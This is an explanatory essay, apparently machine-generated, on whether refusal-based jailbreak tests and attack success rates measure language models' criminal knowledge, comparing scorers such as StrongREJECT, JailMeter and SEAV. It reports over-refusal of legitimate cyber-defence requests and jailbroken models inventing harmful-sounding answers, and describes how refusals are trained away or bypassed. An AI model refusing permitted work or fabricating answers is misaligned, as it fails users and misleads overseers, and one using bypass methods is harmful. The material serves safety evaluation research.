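# Whether refusal-based jailbreak tests measure what language models know about crime

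## What a model will say and what it knows

Large language models are programs that respond to text with text. The companies that build them train them to refuse requests for help with crime, and most safety tests check whether that training holds. A tester sends the model a list of harmful requests and calculates its refusal rate, which is the share of those requests it declines to fulfill. In other tests, the tester tries to get around the refusals and counts how often this works.

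Such counts do not measure a model's criminal knowledge, meaning correct information that would help someone commit a crime. A model may comply with nine requests out of ten but give nonsensical answers, or refuse requests it could have answered correctly. This can happen because a model's tendency to comply and its knowledge come from different stages of training.

### Where the facts and the refusals come from

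The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. A language model has to predict how a passage of text continues. When it predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, it learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia because encoding this in its weights helps it predict sentences about Canberra.

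*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, and that the link appears early in training. A more controlled experiment, in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), put invented facts into the training text of small models at varying rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In *LMEnt* (2025), however, a model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, and frequency alone did not explain which ones.

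None of these experiments concerned crime. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that models should know rather little about crime, because developers do not set out to collect expert criminal material and the material that training text does contain is often fragmentary, outdated or mixed with misinformation. This is plausible for specialist knowledge but less so for ordinary knowledge. For the benchmark in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose 313 forbidden requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Answers that easy to find are probably in training text too, perhaps many times over.

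Refusal comes later, in post-training. Developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward the replies they want and penalise the ones they don't. This changes which replies the model tends to produce, and it can do so without deleting any fact. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss, reports that the released model scored 0.0 on one long-form biology test because it refused to comply, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline on the same test. That training also improved its biology and its use of a web browser, so the gain cannot all be counted as knowledge the model already had.

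Refusals can depend on quite superficial features of a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, where every request was legitimate. A safety-focused model refused 19.5% of them, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%. Requests containing words associated with attacks drew refusals 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for requests with equivalent meaning but without those words. A model is unlikely to know less about a question because it contains the word "exploit", so these refusal rates are a poor basis for ranking the three models' knowledge of computer security.

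### What each kind of test records

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The usual summary of a jailbreak test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the test counts as successful by whatever rule it uses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and 66 of them reported this rate.

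An attack success rate depends heavily on the last clause of that definition, the rule for what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the rule as a function that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judgment can come from a person, a simple search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether another model's reply counts as harmful or as a successful jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe a range of possible rules. The loosest counts any reply that does not refuse as a success, even a wrong one, and the strictest requires a correct, complete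 and usable answer. Unless the rule is near the strict end, an attack success rate of 90% may mean only that the model refused one time in ten.

A knowledge-recall benchmark scores a model's answers to factual questions against an answer key, whether the model writes the answers or picks them from options. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal how stage magicians do their tricks. A refusal test with 100 questions about tricks marks each response "declined" or "replied", so a fluent but wrong explanation of the vanishing coin gets the same mark as the correct one. A recall benchmark compares the explanation with the magician's notes.

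The benchmark has a weakness of its own. A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so a low score, such as the 0.0 for gpt-oss, can mean ignorance or unwillingness. Testers can get around this by using a version of the model that does not refuse, or by asking questions innocuous enough that the ordinary version answers them. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used had innocuous questions, and only one of their four main tests drew substantial refusals.

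### Four things "knows" can mean

Even when a model doesn't refuse, the claim that "the model knows how the trick works" is ambiguous. It may mean that the model's weights contain the fact, or that the model can state it when asked, tell it from a falsehood, or use it in a plan.

Holding a fact is the hardest of these to observe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for this by recreating the conditions of pretraining. They give the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and let the model continue. In a variant, they end the same passage with a direct question. If more than half of the gradable replies to either prompt are right, they say the model encodes the fact. For the coin trick, the prompt would be a page of a conjuring manual that breaks off at "the coin is now in the performer's".

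Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, take a different route and define knowledge by ranking. Collect right and plausible wrong answers to a question, form every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and let some scoring method based on the model rate them. Then

knowledge of the answer = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs.

If a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six right-wrong pairs, and a model that ranks the right answer higher in five of them scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The ranking can be external, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or internal, based on a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. On about 1,700 questions, with three small open models, the internal ranking showed more knowledge than any external one, by a relative average of 40%. The gap ranged from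 14% for one model to 57% for another, so the average is not a reliable guide to other models. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

Most people take knowing a fact to mean being able to state it, or free recall. Models can recall fewer facts than they hold. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of them, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer at once. Letting the models reason first cut the failures to 11–12%. The standard was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them in reverse (for example, naming the magician when given the trick).

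The shortfall in recall was largest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from much-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from little-visited ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. If criminal facts behave like other rare facts, a model may well encode some that it can't easily recall. However, the study has no data on whether criminal facts follow this pattern, and Wikipedia is very different from an underground forum.

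Recognition, or telling a fact from a falsehood, requires less of a model than supplying the fact. The model only has to pick the right account of the coin trick from four, or confirm that a given account is true. In the same study, most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to supply the answer themselves, but not when they could choose it from a list.

A model can also know a fact without being able to use it. It might explain the coin trick perfectly and still write a five-minute act in which the coin vanishes before the audience has seen it. VENOM, Yan and colleagues' test of criminal ability, tests several of these kinds of knowledge separately, with open-ended questions for recall, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for recognition, and planning tasks for use. The planning tasks are harmless counterparts of harmful ones, so a good score indicates that a model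 can put steps in order, but not that it knows the criminal facts a harmful plan would need.

### Willingness as one factor in three

For a model to give a correct harmful answer, it must hold the answer, agree to reply, and get the answer out intact. Over a set of harmful questions, that gives

c = k × w × s

where k is the share of questions whose answers the model knows, in the sense of holding them; w is the share of those that it agrees to answer; s is the share of those that it then states correctly; and c is the share of all the questions that end in a correct harmful answer. Lucky guesses fall outside the formula, which matters mainly for multiple-choice tests. The last factor, s, absorbs everything that can go wrong between holding and stating: failures of recall, any damage a jailbreak does to the model's accuracy, and deliberately false answers given in place of a refusal.

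Souly and colleagues used a similar idea in an earlier scoring formula, reasoning that a model must be both willing and able to give useful help. They multiply a term that is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise by the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the reply is. Splitting capability into k and s distinguishes a model that never learned the answer from one that knows it but garbles it.

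A refusal count measures only w. Two imaginary models show how misleading that can be. Suppose that whenever either model knows an answer and agrees to give it, it states the answer correctly, so s is 1. Suppose also that willingness is independent of knowledge, so each model is equally likely to refuse a question whether or not it could answer it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 80% | 20% |
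| Requests answered | 5% | 90% |
| Refusal rate | 95% | 10% |
| Correct harmful answers | 4% | 18% |
| Correct harmful answers without refusals | 80% | 20% |

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests. Model A answers 50 and gets 40 right, while Model B answers 900 and gets 180 right. A's higher refusal rate makes it look far safer, and as things stand it is, since it gives less than a quarter as much correct information as B. But if the refusals were removed and each model's accuracy stayed the same, A would give 800 correct answers and B would give 200.

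On these numbers, a fairly poor jailbreak could reverse the ranking of A and B without removing all of A's refusals. A matches B once it answers 22.5% of requests, since 0.80 × 0.225 = 0.18. If the jailbreak also cuts A's accuracy by a quarter, to 0.60, A has to answer 30% to match B.

The independence assumption may not hold. Developers may filter a subject out of the pretraining text and also train the model to refuse questions about it, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for gpt-oss. To the extent that the filtering works, the model will refuse most often on the subjects it knows least about. The comparison between A and B still holds without the assumption. If A replied only to questions it could answer, it would still give correct harmful answers only 5% of the time, and if B refused only questions it could answer, it would still give them 10% of the time. With models closer together,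 the overlap between what each model knows and what it refuses could decide which gives more correct harmful answers, and a refusal rate doesn't measure that overlap.

### Who needs which quantity

A developer checking a product that runs on its own servers is interested in c, measured under the conditions in which customers and attackers reach the model. That measurement should include refusals. The developer can monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, and change the model for every user at once if a jailbreak starts to spread. It may also care about w for its own sake, because a reply that should have been a refusal breaks its policy even when the content is wrong. In the example, the developer would rather have Model A online.

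Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, have to be assessed differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove the safeguards of such models far more easily than those of closed ones, and that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. Whoever has a copy can therefore control the model's willingness to answer, so the assessor has to set w to 1 and look at k × s, which makes Model A the worrying one. Wallace and colleagues criticize earlier open-weight releases because their developers estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the version they released.

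The developer of a hosted model also has some use for k × s, because a new jailbreak can raise w overnight, while the facts in the weights stay the same until someone retrains the model. Wallace and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, kept for testing and not trained to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might extract from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

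## How jailbreak success is scored, and what is counted wrongly

Jailbreak researchers disagree on what counts as success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven jailbreak studies and found almost as many scoring rules. One study searched replies for refusal phrases. Another trained a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to recognise replies that matched the request. Others used a language model to decide whether the reply was responsive, harmful, or in breach of Meta's or OpenAI's usage policy.

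### One wrong answer under five rules

Someone jailbreaks the imaginary model from earlier, whose developer trained it never to reveal how stage magicians do their tricks, and asks how to make a coin vanish. It replies, "The magicians will never forgive me, but here goes! Paint the coin with clear nail varnish, which makes metal invisible under a spotlight. Hold it up in your left hand and pass your right hand slowly across it. Then turn on the spotlight, and the coin is gone."

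Nail varnish does not do that, but the reply still counts as a successful jailbreak under most of the scoring rules in use. The rules are listed here from loosest to strictest.

| Rule | What it checks | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Whether the reply contains wording such as "I can't help" | Success |
| Classifier | Whether the reply resembles earlier examples of forbidden text | Success |
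| Judge model | Whether the reply breaks the policy or does harm | Success |
| Completeness | Whether the reply understands the request and answers all of it | Success |
| Correctness | Whether outside sources support each step | Failure |

Writing this reply requires no knowledge of conjuring, but four of the five rules would probably count it as a successful jailbreak.

### Refusal phrases and classifiers

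Searching for refusal phrases is easy, but it can count a real answer as a refusal and a non-answer as a success. The search would have recorded a refusal if the model had begun "I'm sorry to spoil the magic, but" and then given the true method, and a success if the model had only made a joke about rabbits.

The joke is an example of what Souly and colleagues call an empty jailbreak. One published jailbreak had a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and its inventors had printed the beginning of a reply in which the model seemed to be starting on dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues ran the jailbreak themselves in 2024 and found that most of the full replies were empty or incoherent.

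They then measured how far automatic scorers differ from human raters. They put 60 forbidden requests to four models, using 17 jailbreaks. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so the fourth was a model whose makers had trained away its refusals, which ensured that some replies were truly harmful. Five people rated the replies, and the median rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the reference for 1,361 of them. The bias in the table below is the scorer's rating minus the human one, averaged over all replies, so a positive number means the scorer overstated success.

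| Scorer | Bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| Judge model asked whether the model refused | +0.354 | 0.407 |
| Judge model asked whether the reply has harmful information of a given kind | +0.232 | 0.291 |
| Judge model asked how harmful the reply is | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| Judge model asked how far the reply violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.152 | 0.205 |
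| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT, with a judge model | +0.012 | 0.077 |

The phrase search also ranked the jailbreaks wrongly. For the 17 methods tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so methods it rated as stronger tended to be ones that people rated as weaker.

Classifiers varied widely in how closely they matched human ratings. HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained to recognise successful attacks, came close. OpenAI's moderation classifier understated success, with an average error of 0.761 on replies that people considered at least partly harmful, perhaps because a calm, correct explanation contains little of the language that such a filter responds to. A success rate based on this classifier would miss the replies that matter most for a study of what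 models know.

Most jailbreaks scored low on StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' own scorer. Of the 37 methods they tried on their full set of 313 requests, only two averaged above 0.5 against GPT-4o. But when they counted only the best-scoring method for each request, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three models they tested. An attacker who tries many methods may therefore get much more out of a model than the typical jailbreak's score suggests, provided that high-scoring replies are also true.

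### Judge models and the tone of a reply

Yan and colleagues tested whether judge models notice when a reply has no real content. They wrote 50 harmful questions with factually correct answers, then replaced a growing share of the facts with false ones, from none to all. They kept the malicious opening and closing of each answer the same. Four models judged 100 question-and-answer pairs at each level, using five prompts from earlier jailbreak studies.

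When a quarter to three quarters of the facts were replaced, the judge models flagged only slightly fewer answers as successful jailbreaks. When all the facts were replaced, they still flagged 98–100% of answers under one prompt and 82–100% under another that asked for a grade of harmfulness. Under two prompts built around Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, they flagged 65–95% and 45–94%, depending on the model. Yan and colleagues count all of these as false positives and conclude that the judges respond more to toxic language than to facts.

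That is a fair conclusion about what the verdicts show about knowledge. It is less fair to the prompts, because none of the five includes an instruction to check whether the answer is true. Under one of them, the judge decides only whether the text answers the question or refuses. This prompt produced the lowest rates, from 0% with one model to 60% with another, so it did best by Yan and colleagues' measure. But it did worst by its own rule, because false answers still count as answers and the judges should have flagged all of them.

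The 98–100% result is harder to excuse because the judge's prompt required it to rate a reply safe if the reply sounds willing but lacks the harmful content the user asked for. An answer with all its facts removed arguably fits that description, but the judges almost never rated such answers safe.

Judges of this kind can also affect which jailbreaks researchers develop. If a judge approves replies for their tone, a researcher who keeps adjusting a jailbreak until the judge approves will end up with replies that sound criminal. One benefit, according to Yan and colleagues, is that criminals can't use such a judge to correct their instructions either.

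Their false answers were artificial, but models produce similar ones on their own. Mei and colleagues, in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), introduced BabyBLUE, a benchmark that addresses hallucinated successes, in which a jailbroken model makes up an answer that looks harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues, summarising this work, say that commonly used judges count some of these made-up answers as successful attacks. They add that the problem may affect some jailbreaks more than others, because a method that works by confusing the model is also likely to make it produce nonsense.

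### Complete answers

Huang and colleagues propose a stricter scorer, JailMeter, which counts an attack as successful only if the reply shows an understanding of the malicious request and answers it completely. They reason that a model without safety training would treat a harmful question like any other, so a jailbreak has fully worked when the model does the same.

Jailbroken replies often contain a lot of irrelevant material, such as role-play or disclaimers, which can mislead a judge. JailMeter therefore removes this material before judging the reply. One language model splits the reply into pieces, and another picks those relevant to the original question. Two more rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the second model keeps revising it until the combined rating stops improving. A final model receives only the selected pieces and judges whether they answer the question.

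To test JailMeter, Huang and colleagues wrote 60 malicious questions, applied 11 jailbreaks to each, and collected GPT-4o mini's replies. They threw out replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry", which are easy to classify, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. JailMeter's results matched the labels on 321 of the 330 replies (97.27%).

This agreement is about completeness, because the people who labelled the replies judged whether each one was complete, clear and on-topic, not whether it was correct. They would have given the nail-varnish reply full marks, and JailMeter presumably would have too. A completeness rule can also miss real knowledge. A reply saying only that the coin never leaves the first hand would reveal the secret of many coin tricks, but a strict reader might mark it incomplete.

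### Checking the facts

SEAV, developed by Wu and colleagues, is the strictest of these scorers because it compares a reply with outside sources. It first splits the reply into steps. A language model then searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant to the request. Next, it works out how the steps depend on each other and checks that their order is workable. Finally, it rates from 0 to 1 how well someone could achieve the stated aim by following the reply, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak. Scoring 1,000 replies one after another costs about $200 and takes about nine hours.

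Wu and colleagues tested SEAV and five other scorers on 154 replies that models had written to look harmful but deliberately filled with errors. A good scorer should reject nearly all of them.

| Scorer | Deliberately wrong replies passed as successes |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions, with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES without fact-checking | 79.2% |
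| Judge model | 57.8% |
| Judge model with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

StrongREJECT came closest to human opinion in Souly and colleagues' tests but did worst here. These results are compatible because StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a reply is, and a well-made false answer is both. Giving an ordinary judge web search made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit comes from checking one step at a time.

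SEAV's own 42.2% is still a high error rate if all the replies it passed were wrong. Wu and colleagues did not verify this, so some replies may have contained usable information despite the model's intention. The figure also depends on which language model does the checking. SEAV passed only 18.2% when GLM-5 replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Wu and colleagues describe their results as stable across the models they tried, but these two rates differ widely.

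They then applied SEAV to replies that four public datasets already listed as successful jailbreaks, using only those that set out a sequence of steps.

| Dataset | Successes re-scored | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 (0.0%) |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |

Across the four, SEAV rejected 58 of 245 successes, a little under a quarter, mostly for false claims or faulty procedures. Wu and colleagues call these rejections disagreements. Nobody independently decided which scorer was right, so the rejections don't establish that the successes were scored wrongly. With 51 replies, the sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points either way. The table does show how much depends on who labelled the data. Wu and colleagues attribute JailbreakQR's clean result to its better labels, and a success rate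 computed from those labels would need little correction.

SEAV can also be too lenient, because it checks what a reply contains more thoroughly than what it leaves out. In a follow-up check, Wu and colleagues found that instructions as vague as "tighten until secure" could pass, even though they lacked the detail a person would need to carry them out.

Any study that relies on a scorer will miss what the scorer misses. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a plain success rate ignores what the model wrote. They collected over 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models and graded them with StrongREJECT and with a judge model that picked the more harmful of two texts. The two gradings correlated only moderately, at 0.41. Ma and colleagues suggest that more capable models hold increasingly dangerous knowledge behind their safety training. That may be true, but neither grading involved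 checking facts, and the correlation between a model's general ability and its harmfulness score was not statistically significant (0.35, p = 0.149).

### From a wrong count to a claim about knowledge

All this makes a good case that attack success rates overstate how much correct criminal information jailbreaks extract, but it doesn't show that the models know little. In the formula c = k × w × s, a willing model can answer wrongly because it doesn't know the answer (a failure of k) or because it knows the answer but misstates it (a failure of s), so a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance.

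A correct reply is much better evidence. Since w and s can't exceed 1, c can't exceed k, so the model knows at least the share of answers it gets right, lucky guesses aside. Suppose a jailbroken model replies to 90 of 100 questions about magic tricks and gets 50 right. It knows at least 50 answers, and it could know all 100 if it garbled 40 and refused the other 10. Its attack success rate is 90% by the loosest rule, but the share it knows could be higher or lower than that.

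The requests used in jailbreak tests also limit what the results can show about a model's knowledge. Wu and colleagues classified 322 requests that had drawn multi-step replies. Only three asked purely for facts, and almost all the others asked for a procedure. A model might know every relevant fact and still fail by putting the steps in the wrong order, an error that would not lower its score on a recall test. Even with perfect scoring, a jailbreak test would therefore measure a mix of what a model knows and how well it can plan.

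### Wrong answers still break the rules

A reasonable reply to these complaints about loose scoring is that many safety tests were never presented as measures of knowledge. They check whether a model follows its developer's policy. The magician's model broke that policy when it recommended nail varnish, and the breach matters because the model may answer correctly next time.

Wu and colleagues accept this point. They say that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, whether or not it could answer correctly. They add that SEAV would understate the risk in these cases, because it would record a willing but wrong reply as a failed attack. They offer SEAV as an addition to refusal tests, and note that it could count any reply other than a refusal as a failure of the model when the task calls for it.

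Refusal tests are therefore a valid check of compliance, as long as the tester can tell a refusal from an answer. The phrase search isn't very good even at telling them apart, as the reply that opened with an apology showed. A judge model used only to classify text as an answer or a refusal makes the right distinction, but in Yan and colleagues' test, four models did this so inconsistently that one of them missed every answer.

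### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published success rates often aren't a sound basis for comparing models or jailbreaks, even without any claim about what the models know.

Some studies count success differently for the methods they compare. In one, a new jailbreak had a reported success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older method. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the new method and used a scoring model to choose the best, but generated only one reply with the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between the two methods could therefore come largely from the number of tries.

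Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. They gave a Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each and without any jailbreak. They counted a request as successful if any of its 50 replies qualified, and 83% of requests were. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study reached 88% on the same model, but that study used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

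A best-of-many rule has a further drawback as a measure of knowledge. Someone who asks for the coin trick 392 times gets 392 explanations and needs to know some conjuring to pick the right one. The tester's scoring model picks the one that looks most like a success. If only one of the 392 is correct, the tested model has produced the fact, but hardly in a form a beginner could use.

Judge errors can distort comparisons too. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge flags, and f the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is then

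m = t × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks truly succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and a judge scores about 80% of replies from each correctly. The judge catches 76% of successful jailbreaks of the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. A similar problem arose in practice when the makers of one jailbreak noticed that two of their judges often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely saw with other models.

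Suppose correctness is the standard and the judge behaves as in Yan and colleagues' worst case, flagging 98% of replies that contain no true facts. If it flags at least the same share of replies that do contain them, the same formula puts m between 98% and 100%, whether a is 10% or 90%. The measured rate is then almost useless for estimating the share of replies that contain real knowledge. Yan and colleagues made their false answers by hand to sound malicious, so f is probably lower on ordinary replies, but few studies report it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and jailbreak, and correcting for them where they differ.

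### Which crimes the tests ask about

A success rate also depends on the list of requests, and some lists contain requests that are barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests that were supposed to break major providers' usage policies, including questions about how adult websites charge subscribers. A correct answer to such a question adds to the success rate without showing any knowledge of crime. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Models answered 31–52% of the full list without any jailbreak.

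The harmful requests tend to concern the same few crimes. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the types of crime in earlier benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 requests, covers five, and most of the others they give a figure for cover between eight and 13. AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its requests ask for bomb-making instructions. A model could do well on AdvBench by learning a handful of subjects, so a high success rate on it is little evidence about other subjects.

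Tseng and colleagues instead used the California Penal Code and the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, to identify 76 types of crime, and wrote 630 questions about them. They took 41 of the types from chapters of California law that earlier benchmarks had largely neglected, and the full list includes crimes against animals and the environment. Each question had to be specific and have an answer based on verifiable facts. In tests of 16 models with up to ten jailbreaks, attacks worked better on questions about crimes against society, such as bribery or trafficking, than on those about crimes against individuals.

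Wider coverage gives a better picture of where models comply, but compliance doesn't show that a model knows about a crime. The result about crimes against society may reflect gaps in refusal training as easily as better information. The benchmark also has an average of only about eight questions for each of its 76 types of crime, so one extra success raises the rate for a type by some 12 percentage points. It is therefore better suited to comparing broad groups of crimes than to ranking individual types.

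### Answers that are partly refusals

Most of the rules described so far assume that a reply either refuses or complies. Developers have begun to train models to do something in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to answer harmless questions directly and to give general guidance without operational detail when a subject is sensitive but not entirely off limits. When it can't safely help at all, it learns to decline, give a reason and suggest an alternative.

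In the reinforcement-learning stage, where a model learns from rewards, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. Suppose that a complete answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. It earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a careful general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training on such rewards makes bare refusals less common even when the model gives away no more dangerous detail than before. Under the new policy, for example, a question about the methods of car thieves can receive a broad overview of well-known ones.

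Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. OpenAI's automatic grader rated the two about equally safe on malicious requests. But the new version's safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a bare refusal scores 1. Counting every non-refusal as a success could therefore show a rise in successful attacks where the grader found no such rise in harm.

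The opposite error is also possible. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 apologises, declines to give details, and then offers several paragraphs of general guidance. A phrase search would count this as a refusal because of the apology, and a completeness rule would count it as a failed attack. A judge asked whether the model is answering could reasonably decide either way. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

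A count of successful jailbreaks also misses changes in how much unsafe replies reveal, because it gives a vague reply the same weight as a detailed one. When Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe replies to biology requests, 42.7% of those from the older model o3 posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. The models differ in much more than their safety training, so the drop can't all be attributed to the training method.

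Partial answers make it harder to tell what a model knows from its replies. Suppose the magician's model replies that it won't explain the vanishing coin, but that such tricks generally rely on misdirection and practised handling. It could give that same reply whether it knew the exact method and was withholding it or knew nothing more than it said.

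## When a model that refuses does know the answer

A refusal shows even less about what a model knows than a partial answer does, because it contains no facts to check. The argument that refusal tests understate criminal knowledge starts from this point. If a model learned facts useful to criminals in pretraining, and refusal training changed its replies without removing much of that knowledge, it could refuse every harmful request and still know the answers.

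The argument shows only that a model can refuse a question and still know the answer. Whether this is true of a particular model depends on how far both premises hold for it.

There is good evidence that models learn dangerous facts, at least in some subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered 84.8% of questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A correct choice doesn't show whether the model could have given the answer without seeing the options, or where it learned the fact, though pretraining is the most likely source. It is less safe to assume that a model knows obscure facts, or subjects that its developer filtered out of the training text.

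The claim that refusal training leaves knowledge largely intact needs more support. Researchers have tested it by looking at what happens inside models when they refuse and by comparing a model's scores with and without its refusals.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In the first kind of study, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three open models with seven or eight billion weights each. As a model reads a prompt, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which also carries information about the text before it. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

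At each point, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused (H) and for harmless requests that it answered (B). They then scored other requests with

d = cos(h, H) − cos(h, B),

where h is the hidden state for the new request and cos, the cosine similarity, measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive d means the request is closer to the refused harmful group, and a negative d means it is closer to the answered harmless group.

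The most informative requests were the ones the models got wrong, by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. For these requests, the scores at the end of the request mostly matched whether it was harmful, while the scores at the end of the prompt matched whether the model refused. This suggests that the models represent harm and refusal separately, and that a model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful.

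Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these signals affect behaviour. They added the difference between the harmful and harmless averages to the hidden states of harmless requests. At the most effective layer, or stage of processing, this made Llama 3 refuse 94% of these requests. Adding a similar difference for refusal made it refuse 100%.

Both changes caused refusals, so the researchers used a second question to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, pushing the model towards harm changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it towards refusal generally did not. Further training that made the models accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

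The signal was clearer in some models than in others. When Zhao and colleagues used it to detect harmful requests that the models had accepted, it caught 93.9% of them for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2.

The experiments support the idea that refusal is a fairly superficial behaviour, but they don't test whether the model knows the facts it refuses to give. A model can recognise that a question is harmful without knowing the answer, just as the magician's model could recognise a question about a secret trick without knowing how the trick works.

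### Scores with and without refusals

Retraining can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This suggests that the retraining neither added nor erased much scientific knowledge, so the released version probably knew most of what the retrained one did.

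The released model's score of 0.0 on the biology test, where the human expert baseline is about 20%, therefore did not show how much it knew. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the later improvement in biology to the end of the refusals and to better use of a web browser.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026) provide a more detailed comparison in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. They made three versions each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that comply with harmful requests. They trained one version with rewards, trained another on example replies, and edited the weights of the third directly.

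The maths score in the table below is the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A valid harmful reply complies with a harmful request and also passes a validity check. The last column shows how often each version made up information when asked about things that don't exist.

| Version | Maths score | Harmful requests complied with | Valid harmful replies | Made-up answers |
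|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 83.8% | 23.6% | 19.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, rewards | 83.7% | 74.4% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
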